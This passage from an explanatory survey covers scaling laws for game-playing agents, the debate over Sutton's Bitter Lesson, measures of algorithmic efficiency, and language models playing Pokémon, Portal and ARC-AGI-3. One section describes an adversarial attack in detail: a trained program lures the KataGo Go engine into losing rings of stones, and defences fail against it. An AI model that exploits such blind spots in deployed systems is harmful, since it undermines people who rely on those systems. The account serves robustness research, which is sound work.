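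Hilton and colleagues applied this to three simple video games, a digit-recognition task and one-on-one Dota 2. For Dota 2 they varied the LSTM's size from 8 to 4,096 units and trained for up to 82.6 billion steps. The best number of parameters grew roughly as compute^0.76, so with ten times the compute, the best network is nearly six times as large but trains on only 1.7 times as much experience. In the three video games the exponent ranged from 0.40 to 0.65. The researchers consider these exponents uncertain, mainly because they could not tune the learning rate separately for every compute budget.

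The amount of training needed varied far more between tasks than the exponents did. To use compute most efficiently, a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on recognising digits. Hilton and colleagues estimate, very crudely, that even a network of unlimited size would need 100 to 1,000 times as much experience of Dota 2 as a person to reach the same level.

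In two of the games, a more ordinary measure of performance also changed predictably with compute. In CoinRun, where the agent either gets the coin or doesn't, each tenfold increase in compute divided the ratio of failures to successes by about 2.5 on easy levels and 3 on hard ones. In Dota 2, the TrueSkill rating followed the expected line until it flattened among the best agents. The researchers guess that their networks were nearing the highest level they could reach, but they had too few agents at that level to be sure.

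### Copying a program that plays NetHack

A raw score can rise smoothly with compute if a game awards points often enough. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, found this in eight Atari games and in NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that creates new levels for every game. Their agents learned mainly by imitation. The NetHack agents learned to predict the next action of AutoAscend, a hand-written program that was then the best AI system at NetHack. Because AutoAscend takes little compute to run, the researchers could record about 55 billion steps of its play.

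They trained networks of 200,000 to 200 million parameters with up to 5 × 10^18 FLOP, fitted laws to the results and used them to choose network sizes for two larger runs. These were 32 million parameters for 40 billion steps and 45 million for 55 billion steps. Both agents scored a little better than predicted. At six operations per parameter per step, the runs took roughly 8 × 10^18 and 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP. This was a fairly easy test of the laws, because those budgets are only about 1.5 and 3 times the largest used for the fit.

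The best agent scored 7,784 points with one type of character, compared with 4,504 for the best earlier agent trained only on recorded games. AutoAscend, the program it imitated, averaged 17,274. According to the fitted law, the agent would remain well below that level even with more compute of the same kind. This may be partly because the agent lacks information that AutoAscend uses, which includes events from long ago and everything it carries. The networks imitated AutoAscend better when they could see up to 4,096 earlier steps and the list of their possessions. In seven of the eight Atari games, where the screen shows nearly everything that matters, the agents matched the expert they were copying. They then stopped improving, because imitation trains an agent only to match the expert.

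Tuyls and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on NetHack and again found that the score rose smoothly with compute, though they trained only one agent per setting.

### Forecasts at 10 and 100 times the compute

Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested their scaling laws on runs much further beyond those used to fit them. They argue that a scaling law is valuable mainly for accurate prediction, and that earlier studies of reinforcement learning had rarely checked how accurate their predictions were. They used two games, Starpilot and Craftax. In Craftax, an agent explores a new world in every game, collects materials, fights enemies and descends through levels. They trained agents with A2C, an older relative of PPO that does not limit how much each update changes the agent.

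Their method has three stages:

1. They chose seven budgets from 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP and tried 49 combinations of batch size and learning rate at each, on networks of four sizes. The best batch size rose as compute^0.39 in Starpilot and compute^0.26 in Craftax, while the best learning rate hardly changed.
2. With these settings, they trained networks of different sizes at five budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, ten times each. At a fixed budget, a larger network sees fewer frames of the game, because it uses more operations on each one. The rating first rises with size and then falls, and the peak gives the best size for that budget.
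3. They fitted a straight line to the ratings at these peaks.

To rate agents that play alone, Zheng and colleagues ran all of them on the same 1,024 levels, which were held out of training. They treated each level as a match between every pair of agents, won by the one with the higher score, with a tie worth half a point. If agent A scores higher than agent B on 700 levels, lower on 300 and the same on 24, it gets 712 points out of 1,024, which corresponds to a lead of about 143 Elo points. The random player is rated zero.

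The law for Craftax is

Elo = 223.86 × log10(C) − 1,987

At 10^17 FLOP, the largest budget in the fit, it gives 223.86 × 17 − 1,987, or about 1,819. Each further factor of ten adds 224 points, so an agent should score higher than one with a tenth of its compute on about 78% of levels. Doubling the compute adds 67 points, for an expected score of about 60%. The formula gives about 2,043 at 10^18 FLOP and 2,267 at 10^19. For Starpilot the law is

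Elo = 240.97 × log10(C) − 3,186

which gives 1,151 at 10^18 FLOP and 1,392 at 10^19, and about 80% wins for the agent with ten times the compute.

Zheng and colleagues then trained at both larger budgets. 10^18 FLOP was small enough for them to try several network sizes, so they compared the prediction with the best result they found. At 10^19 FLOP they trained only the size that their laws recommended, ten times in each game.

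| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating at 10^18 FLOP | 1,151.5 | 2,043.0 |
| Best rating found at 10^18 | 1,110.7 | 2,087.5 |
| Rating with the recommended network size at 10^18 | 1,102.6 | 2,062.8 |
| Predicted rating at 10^19 FLOP | 1,392.5 | 2,266.8 |
| Rating with the recommended network size at 10^19 | 1,312.3 | 2,185.9 |
| Gain between the two recommended runs | 209.7 | 123.1 |

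At ten times the compute, the predicted rating was 41 points too high for Starpilot and 45 too low for Craftax. At a hundred times, both predictions were about 80 points too high, which means that an agent with the predicted rating would beat the actual one on about 61% of levels. The Craftax agent reached the rating that the law predicts for 2.3 times less compute, and the Starpilot agent reached the rating it predicts for 2.2 times less. The predictions are accurate enough to be useful for planning an experiment.

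The gains from one run to the next are harder to predict. In Craftax, ten times the compute added 123 points where the law predicted 224, so the larger agent should win about 67% of levels instead of 78%. Starpilot came closer, with 210 points instead of 241, or about 77% of levels instead of 80%. Returns may have started to diminish beyond 10^18 FLOP. But the runs at 10^19 may also have had the wrong network size or settings, since there were no other runs at that budget to compare them with. At 10^18, using the recommended size instead of the best one lost only 8 points in Starpilot and 25 in Craftax, which suggests that the wrong network size would explain only part of the shortfall. A single budget at this scale is not enough to tell whether returns are diminishing.

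The other laws predicted well in their own tests. Batch sizes and learning rates predicted from runs of up to 10^16 FLOP gave an average score of 32.0 in Starpilot at 10^17 FLOP, compared with 32.3 for the best combination. In Craftax the scores were 63.5 and 64.8. At 10^18 FLOP, the recommended network used 31% too many operations per frame in Starpilot and 3% too many in Craftax. In both games, ten times the compute calls for about 2.7 times as many network operations per frame and about 3.7 times as many training frames.

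### What the Craftax record cost

The largest run in Craftax scored 54.0%, more than double the best published result of 20.6%, but it learned from 135 billion frames, about 34 times the 4 billion behind the earlier record. Zheng and colleagues deliberately used so many frames because they wanted to make the best use of compute, not of experience. The result shows that a simple method from 2016 can set a record with enough compute, but not that the method learns more from each frame. The run used 10^19 FLOP, or 0.12 petaflop/s-days, compared with 770 for OpenAI Five, so all the tests of these laws were thousands of times smaller than the largest game-playing projects.

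The Elo law could not have predicted the 54.0%. When the researchers fitted average scores instead of ratings, the line matched the smaller Starpilot runs but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it did not match the runs it was fitted to. Ratings are more predictable partly because they do not depend on the size of each win. An agent that scores one point more than its opponent on every level wins every match, so its Elo lead has no upper limit, although it has achieved very little more. Zheng and colleagues accept that Elo is less informative when the score itself matters. An agent's rating does not show how many tasks it will complete.

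### When a smaller network beat a larger one

Below 10^15 FLOP, the best network size in Craftax did not always grow with compute. Zheng and colleagues found that the larger of two networks did better at 10^14 FLOP, the smaller at 3 × 10^14, and the larger again at 10^15. Because of this reversal, they left the 10^14 runs out of their fits for Craftax batch sizes and learning rates.

They trace it to a quirk of the game. On most levels the agent must defeat at least eight enemies to open the way to the next level, but on the first level the door to the dungeon below is always open. That door lies inside a mountain, surrounded by stone, and reaching it is harder to learn than fighting. Up to 10^14 FLOP, agents of both sizes mostly learned to fight. By 3 × 10^14 FLOP they had learned to reach the dungeon, which brings more reward, and had largely stopped fighting on the way.

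An agent that adds skills needs a larger network, but one that replaces old skills with new ones can reuse the same parameters. In the second case a smaller network has the advantage, because it trains on more frames for the same compute. Replacing skills this way resembles ray interference, in which one source of reward weakens what the agent learns from another. The agents' record of achievements fits this explanation, though Zheng and colleagues present it as a conjecture. They expect that other learning methods may behave differently, and doubt that one scaling law can hold for every game.

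The reversal was temporary and does not show in the overall trend. It also limits how small the experiments behind a forecast can be, because researchers who used only runs below 10^15 FLOP might have concluded that Craftax favours small networks.

### Why the slopes are not directly comparable

Thompson and colleagues' chess figure, which concerns computing power used in play, is included here for comparison.

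| Game | Study | Elo points for ten times the compute | Exponent | Compute counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Jones | 510 | 1.28 | training |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Neumann and Gros | 220 | 0.55 | practice games during training |
| Starpilot | Zheng and colleagues | 241 | 0.60 | training |
| Craftax | Zheng and colleagues | 224 | 0.56 | training |
| Chess | Thompson and colleagues | 242 | 0.61 | play |

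The slopes are very similar for every game except Hex, and Neumann and Gros suggest that groups of games might share an exponent. They cannot explain why the slope for Hex is so much steeper, but they mention that Jones made networks deeper as well as wider, whereas Neumann and Gros kept the depth fixed.

The resemblance among the others may be a coincidence, because the amount of skill an Elo point represents varies from game to game. Luck alone can change it. If a coin toss decides half of all games, a player who wins all the rest still scores only 75%, which is a lead of 191 points. Without the coin toss, the same player's lead would be unlimited. The studies also define a win differently. Hex players compete directly, while Craftax agents play separately and the higher score wins.

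The way researchers run the rating games also affects the slope. When Neumann and Gros varied how randomly the same Connect Four agents chose their moves, the slope of rating against network size changed. The choice of opponents also matters, because a single rating cannot represent strategies that beat one another in a circle. DeepMind built AlphaStar's league to avoid this problem. To check his Hex results, Jones rated every agent again using only its games against one top agent. The curves kept the same shape, but the slope rose from 510 points to 600.

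## How much of the progress was due to compute, and how much to better methods?

Scaling laws describe how a single method improves with more compute, but researchers changed methods many times between TD-Gammon in 1992 and OpenAI Five in 2019. The best-known argument for giving compute most of the credit is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning.

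### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the falling price of computing. The available compute hardly changes during a single research project, so building in human knowledge of the task is one of the few ways to get better results. Over a slightly longer period, far more compute becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake methods that depend on human knowledge. Sutton names search and learning as two kinds of method that can use almost any amount of compute. Knowledge and compute need not conflict in principle, but working on one leaves less time for the other, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale up.

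Sutton sees the same pattern in several fields. Researchers build in their knowledge, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who took the opposite approach. In chess, most researchers had tried to use the special structure of the game, but a program based on massive search beat Kasparov. Those researchers objected that brute force was not a general strategy and that people do not play that way. In Go, he says, the effort that went into avoiding search proved "irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search at scale and learned to judge positions through self-play. His other examples are speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that researchers should stop building in their ideas about space, objects or other agents, and build in only general methods that can discover such things.

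The games only partly fit Sutton's account. Deep Blue relied on massive search, but people had designed the features it used to score positions. Go fits better, because AlphaGo learned from human games and AlphaGo Zero then did without them. In StarCraft II, however, AlphaStar still depended heavily on human games later in 2019. Sutton does not say how long the long run is, so AlphaStar does not refute him, but it shows that human knowledge can remain valuable in a project with more than a thousand chips.

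### What people still build in

The roboticist Brooks replied with *A Better Lesson* about a week after Sutton's essay appeared, arguing that researchers have only moved the human contribution to a different place. His main example is the convolutional network, the standard design for recognising images at the time. People designed it to apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so it does not have to learn separately that a cat on the left looks like a cat on the right. Brooks thinks that learning this from data would require many orders of magnitude more computation for training. People also choose the rest of the network's structure and put their knowledge into the labels on the training pictures.

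Brooks also objects to the amount of data, money and power that large networks need. A network may need millions of examples where a person needs a handful, and only very large companies can afford the biggest training runs. A self-driving car's computers use about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses about 20. Brooks also reports that some chip designers now expect the computing power of a single chip to take twenty years to double, instead of one. If computing stopped getting cheaper, Sutton's advice would lose its main premise, even if he were right about the past.

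Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, made a similar argument about Go more than a year before Sutton's essay. DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa* (from a blank slate). Marcus, a psychologist, replies that what a system can do depends on its built-in algorithms, representations and knowledge, and on its experience. A true blank slate would have almost none of the first three. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero a tree search, a convolutional network, the rules and layout of the board, and a procedure that uses the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's value.

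Marcus points out that DQN, the Atari program, was much closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo. It had no game rules, no tree search and no representation of the game beyond the pixels, the score and the available actions. He suspects that DeepMind tried DQN on Go and failed, though he has no direct evidence. If DQN could not have learned Go well, some of AlphaGo's strength must come from the structure that DQN lacked.

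Later programs did without some of this structure. AlphaZero did not use the symmetry of the Go board, and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. Its successor, MuZero, learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of using the rules in its search, and matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go. But both programs still used tree search. Marcus's argument therefore holds up better for search than for knowledge of a particular game.

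Sutton and Brooks disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends, and he accepts that modern vision networks build in convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". A useful test, proposed in a reader's comment on Brooks's post, is whether built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution mostly passes, but a hand-written list of good chess features may exclude a better feature that nobody has thought of.

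A newer result also supports Sutton's preference for general methods. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, a reinforcement learning study cited in Wikipedia's article *Bitter lesson*, found that general techniques for stabilising a network's training clearly beat improvements designed for reinforcement learning alone. But these techniques are themselves better methods, so the result does not settle how much of the progress came from compute.

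### Reaching the same level with less compute

Researchers can isolate the effect of better methods by measuring how much less compute a later method needs to reach the same performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as this reduction in compute, including reductions from better data as well as better algorithms.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied the idea to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They took AlexNet, the 2012 network, as their standard. In their test, the correct label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of pictures. They then trained newer networks until each did as well. Training compute is the product of three numbers:

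compute = operations per picture × pictures in the collection × passes through the collection

AlexNet needed 0.77 billion operations per picture and 90 passes through the collection of training pictures. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 0.39 billion operations and 4 passes through the same collection. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of (0.77 / 0.39) × (90 / 4), or about 44, halving about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip every two years, would have made hardware about 11 times as efficient.

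The 44-fold figure is approximate. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the learning rate falls during training, which often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient. They credit the saving mainly to techniques useful for many tasks, such as leaving out many of a network's connections, letting information skip layers and choosing the right size of network. These are better methods, but of the general kind that Sutton favours.

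Hernandez and Brown had only two short comparisons for games. AlphaZero's training took 4.4 times fewer operations than AlphaGo Zero's, and it reached AlphaGo Zero's level after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. The operations needed to reach that level in Go therefore fell about eightfold (4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000) in roughly a year. For Dota 2, Rerun needed a fifth of the compute used by OpenAI Five. Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing these rates with those for images, because each comes from one research group over a short time. The later reduction for Stratego was larger, at 60 to 90 times fewer operations.

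### Chess and Go before neural networks

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers decades of play, but its method is indirect. Grace estimates how much strength faster computers would have added and attributes the rest to software. The best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and her estimates are consistent with hardware accounting for about half of that.

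She calls these estimates very noisy because nobody is sure how much a faster computer raises a program's rating. In an experiment from the 1970s, searching one level deeper added about 200 points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000. Each extra level requires a computer about six times as fast, so doubling the speed added roughly 77 points.

A much lower value comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which changed the computers it used for its rating list in 2008. The new computers had processors twice as fast, four times as many cores and a newer type of operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. After subtracting estimates for the cores and the operating system, Grace attributes only 0 to 30 points to the doubling in speed.

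If computers double in speed every two years, hardware accounts for about 39 of the 50 points gained each year by the older value, and at most 15 by the newer one. Part of the difference may be real, because extra search depth helps strong programs less than weak ones.

The Swedish list also shows how easily the two causes get mixed up. Its top rating jumped in 2008, when the list changed its hardware and a new program, Rybka 3, took the lead at almost the same time. The top ratings on other lists, which kept their hardware, rose by roughly 120 points less. Only that comparison separates the program's effect from that of the computers. Software certainly contributed in those years, since a later version of Rybka was about 200 points stronger than the 2006 version on equivalent hardware.

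Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, where a stone is one free move at the start for the weaker player. Doubling the computing power added around 100 Elo points at middle levels of play and less at higher ones, which again suggests that hardware accounts for about half of the progress. Grace also describes a 2008 comparison in which MoGo, a leading program, played about as well with 64 simulated games per move as the weaker FatMan did with 1,024. If a simulated game took the same amount of computing in both programs, MoGo needed one-sixteenth as much.

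Grace's report is from 2013, before AlphaGo, so it doesn't cover the neural networks that transformed computer Go. She also warns that people tend to measure problems on which they are making progress, which would make software progress look faster than it generally is.

### How many frames an agent needs

Better methods can also reduce the amount of experience an agent needs, which Dorner (2021) studied in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*. If an agent needs S frames to reach a given score, its sample efficiency is 1/S, so an agent that needs 50 million frames is four times as efficient as one that needs 200 million. Frames are easy to generate in a simulator, but a robot that learns in the real world is slow and can break, so training it may be practical only if it can learn from few attempts.

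Dorner collected published learning curves for 57 Atari games. To combine the games, researchers put each score on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, then take the median. The number of frames needed to match DQN's median halved about every 11 months. Measured against stronger agents, the halving time ranged from 10 to 18 months. There was almost no progress in 2016 and a burst from 2017, when researchers trained networks to predict the whole range of rewards an action might bring instead of only the average.

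Over the same years, the number of frames the most ambitious projects used per game rose 450-fold, from 200 million for DQN in 2015 to 90 billion. Dorner converts this into playing time as a rise from 38.6 hours to 47.6 years, but "hours" must be a slip for "days", because 200 million frames at 60 a second last 38.6 days. But training also became faster. MuZero processed 20 billion frames in 12 hours, about 1,900 times as many per second as DQN, which took 9.5 days to process 200 million.

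The best median score doubled about every 12 months among all agents, and about every 23 months among agents limited to 200 million frames. Dorner therefore attributes roughly half of the progress to additional frames. Better methods don't account for all of the other half, because agents limited to 200 million frames could still use more compute by using larger networks or training on each frame more often. Both rates are also estimated from a small number of record scores.

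Dorner's data end in 2020. In 2021 EfficientZero, a program based on MuZero, came close to DQN's performance with 500 times fewer frames, or about two hours of play per game. At that rate, the number of frames needed has halved about every nine months since 2015, slightly faster than Dorner's trend, although the test used only 26 of the games. EfficientZero needs fewer frames partly because it uses more compute on each one, searching ahead before every move. A method can therefore look much better when researchers count frames than when they count operations.

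Some apparent progress with few frames also came from a change in researchers' goals. Dorner notes that two of the best 2019 results in this range came essentially from Rainbow, a 2017 program, after researchers adjusted its settings for short training runs. For simulated robots, efficiency doubled every 5 to 24 months when the agent received exact positions and speeds, and every 4 to 9 months when it learned from pictures.

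### Why the credit depends on the order

These measurements seem to let us divide the credit between compute and methods. Hernandez and Brown, for example, multiply the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, and get a 7.5-million-fold increase in what they call effective compute. Counted in factors of ten, compute contributed 5.5 and efficiency 1.4, so compute would get about 80% of the credit. But most of the growth in compute came from buying more chips and running them together, and better methods contributed more than better hardware alone.

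A division like this assumes that a method is worth the same at every scale. Suppose a laboratory has an old and a new learning method, and can train an agent on either a small computer or one with 100 times the power. The agents reach these made-up ratings:

| | Small computer | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| New method | 1,050 | 1,800 |

The laboratory gains 800 points in total. If it buys the large computer first, the rating rises by 200 points and the new method then adds 600, so compute gets 25% of the credit. If it changes the method first, the method adds only 50 points and the computer then adds 750, so compute gets 94%, even though the agents are the same. Averaging over both orders gives compute 475 points and the method 325, but this is only a convention for dividing the 550 points that require both. The order would make no difference if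 the new method added 50 points on either computer.

Real methods behave much like the ones in the table. Based on DQN's learning curve, Dorner doubts that it would have improved at all with billions of frames, and it would have taken far too long to process them. The agents that could use so many frames relied on newer methods that collect experience from many copies of a game at once. A researcher with one computer would have gained much less from those methods.

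OpenAI Five trained with large batches, which in the team's tests needed more compute than small batches to reach the same rating. That makes them a worse method by Hernandez and Brown's measure, but they shortened the training by letting more than a thousand GPUs work at once.

The level of performance that researchers hold fixed matters for the same reason. VGG-11, an image network from 2014, needed about 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, but it eventually became more accurate.

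*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* describes two matches that would test how much of the progress in chess came from better software. In one, a new program plays an old one on the old program's computer, and researchers reduce the new program's share of the computing power until the two play equally well. In the other, they use a modern computer and increase the old program's share instead. As an invented example, if the new program needed only 1% of the old one's computing power in the first match, and the old program needed 10,000 times the new one's in the second, the software would be 100 times better by the first test and 10,000 times better by the second. The results could differ like this because programmers design chess programs for the computers of their day.

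Comparing compute at a fixed level of performance also leaves out the compute that better methods saved in reaching that level for the first time. Hernandez and Brown guess that a scaled-up DQN could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well. No one would pay to run that experiment, so the saving has not been measured. They therefore think their figures understate the contribution of better methods.

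Finding better methods also takes compute. Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run, not the failed attempts and tests before it. EfficientNet-b0 needed 1.8 times less compute than the previous best network partly because its developers had a program try out many designs, and the 44-fold reduction doesn't include the compute used in that search. Rerun's fivefold reduction likewise leaves out the compute used to train OpenAI Five, from which the team learned how to train Rerun. Spending on chips and on people also grew together. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and Hernandez and Brown think this growth was probably important for keeping up the pace of better methods.

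## Does skill bought with compute carry over to unfamiliar games?

All the agents described so far played the game they had practised. Even AlphaZero had to train from scratch for each game, so the compute used for chess did not improve its play at Go. A specialist agent can also face unfamiliar situations in its own game. This may have happened in OpenAI Five's 42 public losses, but the evidence from Go is much better.

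### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

KataGo is a free Go program that learns by self-play with a version of AlphaZero's method. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that its training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100 GPU. If the GPU ran at a third of its rated speed, that would be at least 600 petaflop/s-days, compared with 770 for OpenAI Five. With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

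Wang and colleagues trained a second program to beat KataGo. This attacker learned only from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights against an early, weak version and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. It only needed to find positions that KataGo misjudged, so it did not have to become good at Go.

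The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Because these wins could be dismissed as a technicality, the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

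They then trained another attacker against the protected version, with about 14% of KataGo's compute. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack also works without the passing rule:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
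|---|---|---|
| none (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More computing power during play helps KataGo only a little. It still lost most of the games with ten million simulations per move, which take more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

Human amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. No set of Elo ratings can represent this cycle. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including one in which the bot started with nine free stones. Human players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way. The attacker itself won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had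 trained against, so the programs share the weakness but differ in its details.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days. It won 47% of 400 games against the new version at 4,096 simulations and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000, still by capturing rings. Each win now took the attacker more compute than before, so training KataGo against the attack for much longer might eventually make the attack impractical. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), some of the same researchers tested three defences, including repeated rounds of attack and retraining and a different type of network, but new attackers beat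 all three.

A program trained by self-play learns from the positions that it and its copies reach. KataGo's copies probably never attacked each other's rings in this way, so training did not correct the network's mistake. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real training run on a game as large as Go ends long before reaching one. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against a varied population, as AlphaStar did, might produce more robust agents but require more compute. They also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually easy to exploit. Even so, the scaling laws for board games predict ratings against familiar opponents, and these ratings are a poor guide to how an agent will do against an opponent that looks for its mistakes.

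### Language models in Pokémon and other commercial games

General-purpose models learn from text, images and computer code, and many were trained with far more compute than OpenAI Five. Anyone can ask such a model to play a game it was not specifically trained for. To play, the model needs a harness, the software that shows it the game and carries out its moves. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a harness also controls what the model remembers, which tools it has and how its planning is organised. A good result may therefore depend as much on the harness as on the model.

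*SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent of the same name, built on Google's general-purpose Gemini language models and trained further on recordings of people playing a range of 3D games. The agent sees the screen, uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions such as collecting a material or going to a particular building. In games left out of its training, it completed more tasks than the first SIMA, though it still did worse than people overall. It can also practise in a new game while Gemini sets the tasks and judges the results. This is better evidence of transfer than anything from the specialist agents, but most of the tasks are short, and following an instruction to chop wood is much easier than working out how to win a game.

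Pokémon, a role-playing game that takes a person tens of hours, tests longer plans. Because the game waits for the player, a slow model is at no disadvantage. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three of the eight badges a player needs in Pokémon Red. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that May, with a lot of help from its harness. Joel Zhang, the independent engineer who ran the project, gave it map information read directly from the game's memory and kept improving the software while the model played. He said he gave Gemini no walkthrough, but he did tell it that it had to speak to one character twice to get a key.

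GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed with a harness that supplied only the picture, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Strands Agents, which develops agent software, reports that Claude Fable 5 also beat the game from screenshots. Newer models apparently do some of the work that software did for Gemini in 2025. But nobody ran the old and new models with the same harness on the same game, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

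Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, finished the 3D puzzle game Portal in about 24 hours. According to KOCPC, the model had no web search, and in each round it received a screenshot, the character's coordinates and the camera angle, then planned a series of movements while the game was paused. It therefore didn't need to react quickly or judge its position by eye.

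None of these games was really unfamiliar. Portal came out in 2007 and FireRed in 2004, and the models probably read some of the many online guides to both in training. Slay the Spire 2 is a better test because it came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which the model beat one of the game's randomised daily challenges, but the model could have known the rules and strategies of the first Slay the Spire.

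### Grid games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation had developers invent 135 games to measure how well a player copes with something new. The games make up ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the foundation released in March 2026 and describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). They look much like the grid worlds that reinforcement learning students start with. At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 squares in up to 16 colours, which a language model receives as text. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a square. The game then waits for the next action.

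The games are hard because nobody explains them. The instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They leave out what the keys do, what the shapes represent and what counts as winning. One of the public games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player first has to find out which shape it controls, then what the guards do and where it should go. The first level is easy and introduces the basics, and later levels combine them with new rules.

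The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. They avoided letters, numbers and recognisable pictures such as keys, and they rejected games that resembled existing ones. They considered two of their own games probably too similar if a single program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. They also checked that random play would not solve a level more than once in 10,000 tries, with some allowance for the first level of a game. Only 25 of the games are public. The main published scores come from 55 private games, which are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones.

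Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed. This is why it says humans can solve 100% of the games, though a typical person would not necessarily solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the published records of play that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level,

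level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number taken by the middle-ranked person among those who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as this person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, out of a total of 15.

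Suppose h is 20 on every level. A model finishes the first level in 20 actions, the second in 40 and the third in 25, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.64, so its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.64) / 15, or about 23%. If it had matched the person on all three levels, it would have scored 6/15, or 40%. Using fewer actions than the person on some levels can make up for using more on others, but the game's score cannot exceed the share for the levels completed, which here is 40%.

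Trial and error scores poorly under this formula. If an agent wandered like the Q-learner in the grid world and took 2,000 actions on a level that a person finishes in 20, it would score 0.01%. In practice, the foundation stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as the person.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions in the game count against a player. A model can therefore use any amount of compute during play to get the most out of each action.

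### From 0.5% to nearly 100% in six months

At the release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the private games, at 0.50% after the foundation's recalculation in April. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 0.20%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a second one.

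The last two scores come from the same model run with two different harnesses, so the difference between them is not progress over time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The standard one works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes for itself. The other, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long. OpenAI designed these features for its own products, and they contain no advice about the games.

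In July, OpenAI reported that with the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. It also lost its oldest moves when the record grew past 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many tokens (the pieces of text a model produces). OpenAI Five's LSTM similarly let it retain information from earlier in a game.

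ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
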